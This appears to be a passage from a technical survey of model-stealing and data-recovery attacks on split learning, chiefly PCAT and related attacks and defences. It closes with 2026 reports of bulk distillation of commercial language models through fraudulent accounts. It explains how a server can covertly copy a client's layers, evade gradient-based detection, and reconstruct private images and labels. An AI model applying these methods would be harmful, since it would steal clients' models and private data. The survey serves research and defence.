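Matching the labels in step 2 makes the two clients' gradients more alike, so the pseudo-client and the server's layers are updated in more consistent directions. With 25 images per class on MNIST, the copied model was 1.09 percentage points less accurate than the joint model when the server matched labels and 1.95 points when it did not. With 100 images per class on CIFAR-10, the gaps were 6.01 and 9.06 points. In the U-shaped form, the server cannot see the labels, so it picks its examples at random.

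Delaying the pseudo-client's training also helps, because the server's layers are still close to random in the first few batches and can push the pseudo-client in a wrong direction. On MNIST with one image per class, waiting until the 100th batch raised accuracy from 89.57% to 91.05%. Gao and Zhang advise starting when the joint model's loss begins to fall and its accuracy begins to rise. A server that waits too long misses some of the useful versions of its layers, but they found that even a badly timed start beat Vanilla-PCAT.

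The pseudo-client's loss never affects the server's layers or the gradients the server sends, so the joint model develops exactly as it would without the attack. The client therefore sees nothing unusual, and a detector that inspects gradients won't find the attack. The hospital might not suspect anything until the company stops requesting its smashed data.

### How good the copies were

The main tests used three image tasks, including Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. In each case the client held the first two layers. Gao and Zhang count a group of operations as one layer, so their two-layer client on VGG16 has four convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the whole picture.

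| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | LeNet-5 | VGG16 | MobileNet |
| Client's training images | 54,000 | 45,000 | 90,000 |
| Server's images per class | 5 | 250 | 10 |
| Server's images in total | 50 | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| Accuracy: server alone | 63.38% | 74.16% | 13.62% |
| Accuracy: Vanilla-PCAT | 91.67% | 85.62% | 69.8% |
| Accuracy: PCAT | 96.89% | 89.48% | 73.46% |
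| Accuracy: joint model | about 99% | about 93% | about 80% |

Most of the improvement comes from having the trained server layers. On Tiny ImageNet, Vanilla-PCAT added 56 points to what the server could do alone, and training alongside the client added fewer than 4 more. A company could therefore decide to attack only after training ended and still get most of the benefit.

The "server alone" row is a weak baseline in one respect, since a real company might fine-tune a public pretrained network on its own images, and Gao and Zhang do not compare the attack with that. The company gains from the theft only to the extent that the stolen model is better than the best model it could have built without the client.

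The amount of data the server needs depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, one image per class gave 90.77% and 25 gave 97.91%. On CIFAR-10, ten images per class gave only 49.03%, and the server needed 250 to reach 89.42%. On Tiny ImageNet, one image per class gave 45.40% and 25 gave 77.11%.

The server can carry out the attack even when its own data lacks some classes. Gao and Zhang removed every 3 from the server's MNIST images and every deer from its CIFAR-10 images. A network that the server trained alone could not recognise the missing class at all.

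| Accuracy on the missing class | The digit 3 | Deer |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla-PCAT | 78.91% | 51.5% |
| PCAT | 94.95% | 70.2% |
| Joint model | 99.11% | 95.2% |

Hinton and colleagues' student also learned to recognise a digit it had never seen, but it learned from the teacher's probabilities. In this attack, the server's layers already associate certain features with a 3, so the pseudo-client only has to process an unfamiliar 3 much as the real client would. With four digits missing, overall accuracy on MNIST stayed above 90%.

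Giving the client more layers weakens the attack, though not by much at first. On Tiny ImageNet, the copied model's accuracy was 79.01% when the client held one layer, 78.23% with two, 75.33% with three and 68.63% with four. Holding more layers also means the client does more of the computing, and split learning is meant to reduce the client's share.

The server also has to choose a structure for the pseudo-client without knowing the real one.

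| Structure of the pseudo-client | MNIST, 5 images per class | CIFAR-10, 250 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler than the real client | 73.60% | 87.54% |
| Same | 97.17% | 88.90% |
| More complex | 97.13% | 88.35% |
| Different building blocks | not tested | 84.96% |

A server that knows nothing about the client should evidently favor a larger pseudo-client, since extra complexity barely hurt the results, while too little lowered them by 24 points on MNIST.

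Against the U-shaped form, the server trains a second stand-in for the client's last layers at the same time. With 25 images per class on MNIST, this attack reached 96.98%, slightly below the two-part result. On CIFAR-10 with 250 images per class, it reached 93.28%, higher than the 89.42% for the two-part form, although the server had less information. Gao and Zhang do not explain this. With ten images per class, the U-shaped result was lower, as expected, at 36.31% against 49.03%.

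### The comparison with UnSplit

Gao and Zhang compare their copies with those of *UnSplit*, the earlier attack that does not interfere with training. PCAT had 5 images per class on MNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10.

| | UnSplit, MNIST | PCAT, MNIST | UnSplit, CIFAR-10 | PCAT, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint model | 98.00% | 99.00% | 71.00% | 93.20% |
| Copy, client has one layer | 93.75% | 98.75% | 43.69% | 91.10% |
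| Copy, client has two layers | 63.3% | 96.79% | 22.12% | 78.57% |

The CIFAR-10 columns are not directly comparable, because the joint model was 71% accurate for *UnSplit* and 93.2% accurate for PCAT. Three of the four accuracies for *UnSplit*'s copies are the ones Erdoğan and colleagues had published for their own, smaller networks. A fairer measure is the share of the joint model's accuracy that each copy kept. With a one-layer client, *UnSplit*'s copy kept 62% and PCAT's kept 98%. With two layers, the shares were 31% and 84%, so PCAT is still far ahead.

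PCAT needs labelled data but not the client's architecture. *UnSplit* needs the architecture but no data, and it can still do well if the client is very shallow. In Erdoğan and colleagues' own tests, *UnSplit*'s copy of a single operation at the start of an MNIST network was 97.45% accurate.

PCAT also needs less computation than *UnSplit*, because it trains on the server's few examples, while *UnSplit* processes the client's whole dataset. Gao and Zhang's formulas for computation, applied to their MNIST figures, give about 44 billion operations for copying the client with PCAT and 407 billion with *UnSplit*.

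### Recovering the client's inputs and labels

The server can also use a pseudo-client to reconstruct private images from smashed data. It runs its own images through the pseudo-client and trains another network to reconstruct them from the resulting features. It then feeds that network the real client's smashed data, which it saved during training, and gets a rough image. Finally, it adjusts the image until the pseudo-client produces features close to the real smashed data. Gao and Zhang recovered recognisable images this way, including images from classes missing from the server's data.

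In the U-shaped form, the server can infer private labels by running the client's smashed data through its own layers and then through its stand-in for the client's last layers. When the client kept the last two layers, this correctly labeled 96.58% of MNIST images and 92.57% of CIFAR-10 images. *UnSplit* scored 9.1% and 8.1%, no better than guessing among ten classes. When the client kept only the last layer, *UnSplit* was right every time. It tries each possible label and picks the one whose gradient best matches the gradient the client sent, which works only if the server can closely imitate that layer.

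### Defences tested against the attack

Gao and Zhang tested three defences that a client can apply. Nopeek trains the client's layers to reveal less about their inputs. It adds a penalty for distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence, between the inputs and the smashed data:

$$L = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{DCOR}\big(x, F_c(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\cdot \ell\big(F_s(F_c(x)),\, y\big).$$

A larger $\alpha$ gives more privacy and less accuracy. In the differential-privacy test, the client added random noise to the gradients it received before using them. In the last test, it added noise directly to the smashed data.

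| Defence and task | Joint model, defence off → strongest | Copy, defence off → strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Nopeek, MNIST | 99.0% → 94.3% | 98.0% → 92.6% |
| Nopeek, CIFAR-10 | 93.2% → 62.6% | 82.8% → 55.1% |
| Differential privacy, MNIST | 99.0% → 84.7% | 97.3% → 80.8% |
| Differential privacy, CIFAR-10 | 93.2% → 73.2% | 86.5% → 68.3% |
| Noise on smashed data, Tiny ImageNet | 80.3% → 80.1% | 74.5% → 79.5% |

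Nopeek and differential privacy made the copy worse mainly by making the joint model worse. On CIFAR-10, the strongest Nopeek setting lowered the joint model's accuracy by 31 points and the copy's by 28, so a client would gain nothing by using it.

Adding noise to the smashed data helped the attacker. Gao and Zhang think the noise slows the joint model's training and gives the pseudo-client time to catch up, but they did not test this explanation separately.

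These defences were designed mostly to stop a server from reconstructing private inputs from smashed data, but PCAT does not train its pseudo-client on smashed data. The joint model works only if the server's layers learn to use whatever features the client sends. A defence against copying has to break this link between the server's layers and the client's features without losing accuracy, which is much harder than obscuring the features.

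Homomorphic encryption might prevent the attack by letting the server compute on the smashed data without being able to read it. Erdoğan and colleagues recommend it, but Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, consider it far too slow for training deep networks.

*Functionality and Data Stealing by Pseudo-Client Attack and Target Defenses* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the PCAT paper, explores new defences aimed specifically at PCAT and then improves the attack to counter them. A client's defence that works against the 2023 algorithm may therefore fail against the improved version.

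*Model Rake* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different defence, in which each client has two sets of first layers. A secret rule assigns every example to one set, and an extra training loss pushes the two sets' features apart. A surrogate trained to match both tends towards their average, which is a poor copy of either. On a tabular forest-cover dataset, the defence cut the surrogate's accuracy from 78.99% to 36.87% and barely changed the joint model's accuracy (80.41% to 80.34%). Training took about 8% longer.

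That test used a server that could query the client's layers and match their features directly, so it does not show that the defence would stop PCAT. It might not, because a pseudo-client only has to produce features that the server's layers classify correctly, and it could do that by resembling just one of the two sets.

### Where the server's examples come from

Xu and colleagues object that PCAT depends on having part of the client's private data, which split learning is meant to keep from the server. Gao and Zhang assume only that the server can collect examples from public sources. In most of their experiments, however, including the main results and the comparison with *UnSplit*, they drew the server's images at random from the client's own training set. This favours the attacker, because the server's layers have already trained on features from those exact images. In practice, a technology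 company running the server could not get a hospital's scans from public sources.

Gao and Zhang tested four sources of server images on CIFAR-10: the client's own set, a part of CIFAR-10 that the client never used, an equal mix of that part and ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object, and the ImageNet pictures alone. The more closely the server's images resembled the client's, the better the copy was.

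In the Nopeek experiments, the server's images also came from outside the client's set. With the defence off and ten images per class, the MNIST copy was 98.01% accurate, compared with 97.91% using 25 images per class from the client's own data, so private examples gave no visible advantage on this task. On CIFAR-10, accuracy against a one-layer client was 82.77% with 20 outside images per class, while 50 private ones gave 91.10%. Because the numbers of images also differed, we can't tell how much of this gap is due to their source.

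PCAT therefore does not require private data, contrary to Xu and colleagues' claim, but their objection still limits what the results show. The unused CIFAR-10 images come from the same collection as the client's. Public scans would come from other machines and patients, which is more like the ImageNet case.

Zhu and colleagues retested PCAT's recovery of inputs and labels on CIFAR-10 under harder conditions. The server had as many images as the client, but the two sets did not overlap. The network was ResNet-20, which has far fewer filters per layer than the VGG16 used in the original tests, and the client held between 9 and 15 of its 20 layers. PCAT's recovered pictures got much worse as the client held more layers. In the U-shaped form, its label inference was no better than guessing at the deepest split. The extra data did not prevent this, because the network that turned features back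 into pictures worked well on the server's own images but badly on the client's.

They did not measure how accurate the copied model was, so the retest does not directly contradict the results on copying. But it suggests that the original tests used unusually easy victims, since wide layers near the input pass on more information about each picture. A deep split also does not protect the client by itself. Zhu and colleagues' attack also trains the stand-in to produce features that another network cannot distinguish from the real smashed data, and it inferred about 98% of the labels correctly at the same split where PCAT did no better than chance.

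## How feature-space matching differs from distillation and query-based stealing

In PCAT, the pseudo-client learns only from the task loss, yet its features come to resemble the real client's. Neither of Gao and Zhang's algorithms has a loss that compares the two clients' features. Gao and Zhang did calculate the mean squared error between the two sets of features, but only to assess the result. A real server could not calculate this error, because it can't run the same picture through both clients.

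### What each method compares

Suppose someone copying a model has a photograph of a fox. In distillation, and in query-based stealing such as the attack in *Knockoff Nets*, the victim model also processes the photograph, and the surrogate is trained to match the victim's output or hidden features. If the victim labels the fox a dog, a surrogate trained on the victim's outputs learns to label it a dog.

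In PCAT, the real client never processes the photograph, and the label is the true one, "fox". All the information about the client comes through the server's layers.

| Method | Access to the victim | Training signal | Queries | Timing | What it copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-label distillation | probabilities | difference between the two models' outputs | yes | usually after the victim's training | the model's behaviour |
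| Feature distillation | hidden features | difference between the two models' hidden layers | yes, with internal access | usually after the victim's training | a layer's features, then behaviour |
| Query-based stealing | answers from an interface | error against the victim's answers | yes, within a budget | after deployment | the model's behaviour |
| PCAT | the server's layers, in every version | error against true labels, through the server's layers | none to the client's layers | during training, or after it for Vanilla-PCAT | the work of the client's layers |

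Training on true labels optimizes the copy for accuracy rather than fidelity, and Gao and Zhang report only accuracy. Their figures still imply a minimum fidelity, because two models that are both usually right must often agree. In the main tests, the copy and the joint model must have agreed on at least about 96% of the MNIST images, 83% of CIFAR-10 and 54% of Tiny ImageNet. Actual agreement was probably higher, since both models are likely to fail on the same difficult images, but these results don't show how many of the joint model's mistakes the copy repeats.

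### The experiment that links distillation to PCAT

PCAT developed from an experiment on a complete model in which Gao and Zhang gave the attacker 100 MNIST images. The table compares the attacker's results with the accuracy of the victim model, which was trained on 60,000 images.

| Training of the surrogate | Accuracy | Share of the gap to the victim closed |
|---|---|---|
| True labels only | 73.52% | – |
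| Distillation from the finished victim | 82.06% | 34% |
| Distillation from the victim during its training | 88.44% | 59% |
| Victim, for comparison | 98.82% | – |

Both kinds of distillation used the usual soft-label loss, and only the teacher differed. When the surrogate learned alongside the victim, its early targets were poor and improved as the victim did.

This is a form of distillation along a training path, like Jin and colleagues' method, except that Gao and Zhang used the teacher's current version at every step instead of a few saved copies.

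The two versions also need different access. A fully trained victim model returns the same output for the same image every time, so 100 queries are enough. A victim still in training keeps changing, so the attacker has to query it again at every step, which a customer of a finished service cannot do. A split-learning server cannot query the client either, but it has every version of its own layers. PCAT therefore keeps the changing target and drops the comparison of outputs. The 88.44% result shows that a changing teacher can help on one small task, but PCAT's own results are needed to judge whether the idea works when the attacker has access to only half the network.

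### Whether correct answers imply matching features

Suppose the server's layers give each of two features a weight of 1 and add them. For some picture, the real client sends (2, 1) and the pseudo-client sends (1, 2). Both give 3, so any loss calculated from the output is the same for both. Later in training, the weights have become 1 and 0.5, so (2, 1) gives 2.5 and (1, 2) gives 2, and the loss can differ. Fewer possible features let the pseudo-client match the real client's outputs under both versions of the server than under only one.

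This illustrates how successive server models could narrow the choice, but it proves nothing about real training, because the client changes too. Suppose the real client has moved to (1, 3) by the time the weights are 1 and 0.5, so its output is 2.5. A pseudo-client that stayed at (2, 1) would have matched the real client's output both times but ended up with different features. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) states that following the client's training prevents the pseudo-client from settling on mismatched features, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

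In Gao and Zhang's measurements, more accurate copies had lower feature error. On MNIST, the pseudo-client that was too simple had a feature error of 0.387, while the two accurate ones had 0.133 and 0.141. On CIFAR-10, four pseudo-clients ranked in the same order by accuracy and by feature error. The worst had nearly four times the feature error of the best (0.0511 against 0.0134) but was only about 4 percentage points less accurate, so a copy can stay useful even when its features match less closely.

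The way the attack works should produce some resemblance. Two separately trained networks can hold the same information in a different order, with the feature for pointed ears in position 3 of one list and position 40 of the other. Their features would then look far apart even if the networks were equally good. A pseudo-client, however, has to put each feature in the position where the server's layers read it.

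#### Evidence from model stitching

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015, also involves training through frozen layers. Researchers take the lower layers of one trained network and the upper layers of another, put a simple connecting layer between them, and train only that layer. If the combined network works well, they infer that the two networks use similar features. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) reports that Lenc and Vedaldi found some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places to be compatible with AlexNet, an image classifier.

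The connecting layer usually trains on the task, as a pseudo-client does. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) notes that researchers use as targets either the true labels or the receiving network's soft labels. With soft labels, stitching becomes distillation through a frozen network.

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different random starting parameters. They could stitch each pair together at any layer with almost no loss of accuracy. They also took a network's lower layers after 40, 80 and 160 passes through the data and joined them to its upper layers from after 80 passes. The combined network worked better the longer its lower layers had trained, even though the upper layers had never trained with the 160-pass lower layers. If server layers in split learning behave the same way, successive versions work with broadly similar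 features, which would make PCAT's changing target easier to follow.

Stitching and PCAT differ in how much the new layers can learn. Bansal and colleagues kept the connecting layer simple because a powerful one could turn almost any features into any others, and the test result would then not be evidence about the original networks. As a check, they stitched in an untrained lower network and got much higher error. PCAT's pseudo-client has several trainable layers and takes the raw image as input. Its success shows that it has learned to produce features the server's layers can use, but these need not match the client's features.

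Even a simple connecting layer can make two layers seem more similar than they are. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that they could often join layers from very different depths with high accuracy, although such layers normally do different work. They suggested that the connecting layer was finding other features that happened to give similar results.

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested this explanation by training the connecting layer in two ways. One used the task loss, and the other, direct matching, trained the layer to reproduce the receiving network's own features for the same pictures. They then used each method to find the layer most similar to a given layer of the same network, where the correct answer is the layer itself.

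| Layers correctly matched to themselves | Task loss | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 63.75% | 100% |
| Small vision transformer | 24.17% | 100% |

They also trained detectors to distinguish the receiving network's normal features from those that the connecting layer produced. When the connecting layer was trained on the task loss, the combined networks were still very accurate, but the detectors could usually separate the two sets of features almost perfectly, so high accuracy does not imply that the features match. In some cases, the features moved away from normal during training even when the connecting layer initially passed them through unchanged.

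However, features usually stayed normal when Balogh and Jelasity joined an early layer to the same layer or to its counterpart in another network. PCAT also replaces early layers, so this result may partly explain why Gao and Zhang found fairly close features in their shallow clients. The comparison is loose, since a pseudo-client has far more freedom than a connecting layer and starts from random parameters.

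### Attacks that match features explicitly

Some attacks on split learning make one set of features resemble another, which PCAT does not do. They include the feature-space hijacking attack in *Unleashing the Tiger*, FORA by Xu and colleagues, and SDAR by Zhu and colleagues. All aim mainly to recover the client's private images.

| | Hijacking | FORA | SDAR | PCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server's own data | unlabelled | unlabelled | labelled | labelled |
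| Compares features | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Uses the jointly trained server layers | no | no | yes | yes |
| Interferes with the client's training | yes | no | no | no |
| Network that changes to match | the client | the server's stand-in | the server's stand-in | the server's stand-in |

A hijacking server trains the client's network to produce features that the server can decode. It first trains a pilot network that turns public pictures into features, and a decoder that turns those features back into pictures. A discriminator learns to distinguish the pilot's features from the client's smashed data. The server then sends the client gradients that push its features towards ones the discriminator classifies as the pilot's. When the two sets of features overlap, the decoder can also turn the smashed data back into pictures. The server needs public pictures of the same general kind as the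 client's, such as faces, but it doesn't need to know the client's architecture or task.

The attack recovered digits after about 1,000 training steps and celebrities' faces after about 3,000. Giving the client more layers mostly just slowed it down. A server with only celebrity pictures could still recover photographs of infants. According to *SplitOut* (2023), all the hijacking attacks proposed by then aligned features in this way and discarded the original task.

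The discriminator compares whole collections of features, and the server cannot check whether both networks give the same features for the same picture. If foxes and dogs were equally common, a client that swapped their features could still pass the discriminator. *Unleashing the Tiger* acknowledges that its method matches feature spaces without making the two networks functionally equivalent. Matching feature spaces is therefore not enough for a server that wants to copy a classifier.

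In FORA, the client trains normally while the server trains a stand-in to match it, using a discriminator and a statistical measure of how far apart two collections of features are. The stand-in needs no labels and doesn't use the server's trained layers. To test FORA on CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues gave the server 5,000 pictures from CINIC-10, excluding any that were also in CIFAR-10. They gave PCAT 5% of the client's own pictures. With the client holding two layers, they then compared each stand-in's features with the real client's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

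| Attack, CIFAR-10 | Mean squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| UnSplit | 1.041 | 0.200 |
| PCAT | 0.528 | 0.592 |
| FORA | 0.274 | 0.810 |

On a dataset of celebrity faces, the cosine similarity was 0.480 for PCAT and 0.778 for FORA. Xu and colleagues conclude that PCAT makes features that suit the server's layers but fails to imitate the client. The scores support the claim about imitation, since explicit matching got much closer even with pictures from another collection. But the comparison covers features and recovered pictures, not the stand-ins' classification accuracy, so it does not show that PCAT makes a worse copy of the joint model. On CIFAR-10 with four client layers, FORA's recovered pictures scored slightly below PCAT's on two of three measures, and both attacks did badly.

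SDAR keeps PCAT's task loss and adds a comparison of features. With $\tilde{f}_c$ for the stand-in, $F_s$ for the server's layers and $d$ for the probability that a discriminator gives to features being the real client's, the stand-in's loss is

$$\ell\big(F_s(\tilde{f}_c(x)),\, y\big) \;-\; \lambda \ln d\big(\tilde{f}_c(x)\big).$$

The first term favors features that lead to the right answer, and the second favors features similar to the client's. If $\lambda$ is zero, only the task loss remains, which is the same as PCAT's.

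Zhu and colleagues began with an attack of that simpler kind, which they say has the same framework as PCAT. The stand-in's loss on the server's pictures fell about as low as the joint model's loss on the client's pictures, but a decoder trained on the stand-in's features failed on the real smashed data. They think the stand-in had overfitted the server's pictures.

They then removed parts of SDAR to see which mattered. The table gives the mean squared error of the recovered pictures, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The client held 15 of the 20 layers of a CIFAR-10 network.

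| Attack | Error in recovered pictures |
|---|---|
| PCAT | 0.0568 |
| SDAR without the feature discriminator | 0.0579 |
| SDAR | 0.0212 |

Without the feature comparison, SDAR did no better than PCAT, even though it kept its other improvements, including a second discriminator for the recovered pictures. This is the clearest evidence that explicit matching adds something the task loss lacks, but it is indirect because it comes from measuring the recovered pictures, not the features themselves. The full attack took about a third longer per training step than PCAT. It still worked when the server had only 5% as many pictures as the client, with an error of 0.0297.

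Noise affects copying and picture recovery in opposite ways. In Gao and Zhang's Tiny ImageNet test, the noise that improved the copy also increased the error in the recovered pictures from 0.036 to 0.369. In Xu and colleagues' tests, strong noise cut the structural similarity between recovered and original pictures from 0.830 to 0.394, while the joint model's accuracy stayed at about 71%. To recover the client's pictures, a server has to interpret the features the client actually sends, whereas to do without the client it needs only features its own layers can use. A client could therefore add noise that protects its pictures and still lose its share of the business.

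### When a client copies the server

*EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which one of the many clients in split federated learning tries to copy the server's layers. The attacker has the clients' shared layers and knows the architecture of the server's layers, but it can query the server only for gradients.

The attacker uses these gradients as query results. A generator produces an image for a chosen label, such as "dog", and the attacker sends the image's features to the server with that label. The returned gradient shows how to change the features so that the server's layers predict "dog" more strongly, and the attacker uses it to improve the generator. The attacker then trains a surrogate of the server's layers on the generated images and their labels.

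Earlier attacks of this kind worked poorly while the server's layers were still training, because the same picture produced different gradients at different times. Li and colleagues found that the attacker can benefit from this by training the surrogate from the start. They attacked VGG-11, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, with six layers on the clients and five on the server.

| Attack | No real pictures | 50 real pictures |
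|---|---|---|
| Best earlier attack | 45.5% | 71.7% |
| With training from the start | 74.1% | 76.5% |
| Full EMGAN attack | 81.3% | 83.7% |
| Joint model | 89.2% | 90.1% |

When the surrogate started 50 or more passes late, its accuracy rose quickly but levelled off lower. Li and colleagues think the early generated images are more varied and give the surrogate easier examples to learn from before harder ones. PCAT and distillation along a training path also benefit from an early start, but the mechanism differs. In EMGAN, the server's changing layers affect the surrogate through the images it trains on, whereas in PCAT they are part of the network through which the pseudo-client trains.

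Real pictures could even make the surrogate less accurate. When each client had only two of the ten classes, the attacker with 50 real pictures got a surrogate with 19.5% accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the joint model it attacked. The attack without real pictures produced a surrogate with 65.5% accuracy, slightly above the 63.3% of the joint model in that test.

Moving the point where the network is divided between the parties can protect one party but expose the other. When the client holds more layers, PCAT gets weaker but EMGAN gets stronger.

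### Whether PCAT is extraction from a deployed model

Researchers disagree on how to classify PCAT. Khan and Michalas group it with model inversion, and *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) puts the theft of a client's functionality under data reconstruction. Those labels suit the recovery of private pictures but not the copying of the client's functionality. That copying counts as model extraction because the server takes no files and uses only the access that joint training gives it.

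The full PCAT attack targets an unfinished model that no customer has used, so it is not extraction from a deployed model in the usual sense. Vanilla-PCAT comes closer because a server can begin it after the joint model is in service, but the server still submits nothing to the client's layers.

The attacking server also starts with much of the network. In the MNIST tests, it held about 96% of the parameters, although Gao and Zhang's figures imply that the client's two layers did about 86% of the computation. At the deepest split in Zhu and colleagues' main tests, the server held only 54% of the parameters, which helps explain why PCAT did so badly there.

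This makes PCAT's results hard to compare with those of query-based attacks. PCAT's server already had nearly all the victim's parameters and had to replace only the missing part, while the *Knockoff Nets* attacker had none of the victim's layers. That difference matters when comparing PCAT's copy, which reached 96.89% accuracy from 50 images, with a *Knockoff Nets* surrogate that took 60,000 queries. The usual restrictions on customers would not protect the client from PCAT. A query cap would have no effect because the server makes no queries, and the client cannot hide the model's probabilities because the server calculates them itself.

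## Large-scale distillation of commercial language models

Customers of a commercial language model see only the text it produces, but that is enough for sequence-level distillation. In 2026, the US developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reported that outsiders were collecting their models' output in bulk to train competing models. The companies that Anthropic and OpenAI named are Chinese. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, so it considers these companies' use of Claude unauthorised regardless of what they did with the output.

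### What the developers reported

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's response. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that this was the most detailed of the three developers' reports.

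Writing to US lawmakers in June, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to operators affiliated with Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In September, Anthropic published figures on more companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Anthropic's report | Company accused | Exchanges | Period |
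|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not stated |
| February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not stated |
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not stated |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June |
| September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| September | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
| September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
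| September | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| September | Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The September report also accuses SenseTime and MiniMax, without a count for either, which brings the number of labs to seven.

The two Alibaba counts overlap from 1 May to 5 June, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, the total from 22 April to the end of July was between about 151 million and 180 million. The daily average rose from 640,000 in the first period to about 1.6 million in the second, either because the campaign grew or because Anthropic detected more of it.

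Anthropic's evidence is strongest on who sent the requests. In February, it cited IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has described this evidence but has not published the underlying records. An account also does not always identify the company behind it, because several companies can use the same reseller. Some accounts that Anthropic links to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

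Anthropic's evidence of what the companies did with the answers is more uneven. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs, which would have given Anthropic a fairly direct view of how it used them. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it does not explain how it knows which models the data went into.

OpenAI described a smaller campaign on 30 September. According to *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026), the company first noticed low-level activity on 1 July and saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity but gave no technical evidence, and it was unsure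 whether all the activity was connected.

Google reported a single campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to collect reasoning traces. The Washington think tank CNAS notes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that Google did not identify the actors.

All three developers compete with the companies under suspicion, and Anthropic has used its reports to argue for particular policies. In February, it wrote that the Chinese labs' progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and so isn't evidence that US chip export controls had failed. In June, it urged lawmakers to penalise the labs. The counts may still be accurate, and a provider is often the only party that can see the traffic, but these interests are a reason to want outside confirmation. In October, the think tank SCSP pointed out in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) that nobody had independently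 verified the figures.

### Replies from China

The accused companies have said little in public. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June, and it did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September report, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

The fullest reply to the June letter came from Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote him in their Global Times article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. He argued that distillation is standard across the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" that others could climb. The first point is true but does not answer the charge, because Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate and objects to the fake accounts and the lack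 of permission. Tian is also not a neutral expert, since Anthropic accused his former employer less than three months later.

The Chinese government has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, as Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

### The US agencies' advisory

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI endorsed and extended the accusations in a joint cybersecurity advisory (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy.

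The agencies also listed twelve American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed.

| Models on the agencies' list | Release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 |
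| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", do not exactly match any OpenAI product name. At least eight of the twelve models came out after R1, so they cannot have contributed to the original R1 or V3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also falls outside the agencies' own period.

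The agencies may have meant later versions. *DeepSeek-R1's update leads all open models* notes that DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 without disclosing the new fine-tuning data. DeepSeek was also still releasing models under the V3 name in December 2025. The list could be accurate for some of these versions, but it does little to support the agencies' complaint that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure is for the original V3, and at most three or four of the listed models were available in time for its training.

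In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the DeepSeek-AI Team (2025) write that they pretrained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but the team say they did not add such answers on purpose. They attribute R1's reasoning mainly to reinforcement learning.

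This account is incomplete because the statement about synthetic data covers only pretraining, while R1 also learned from examples that DeepSeek had prepared for V3's later fine-tuning. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of obtaining hidden reasoning traces for R1. Settling that would require DeepSeek's fine-tuning data or OpenAI's logs, and neither company has published them.

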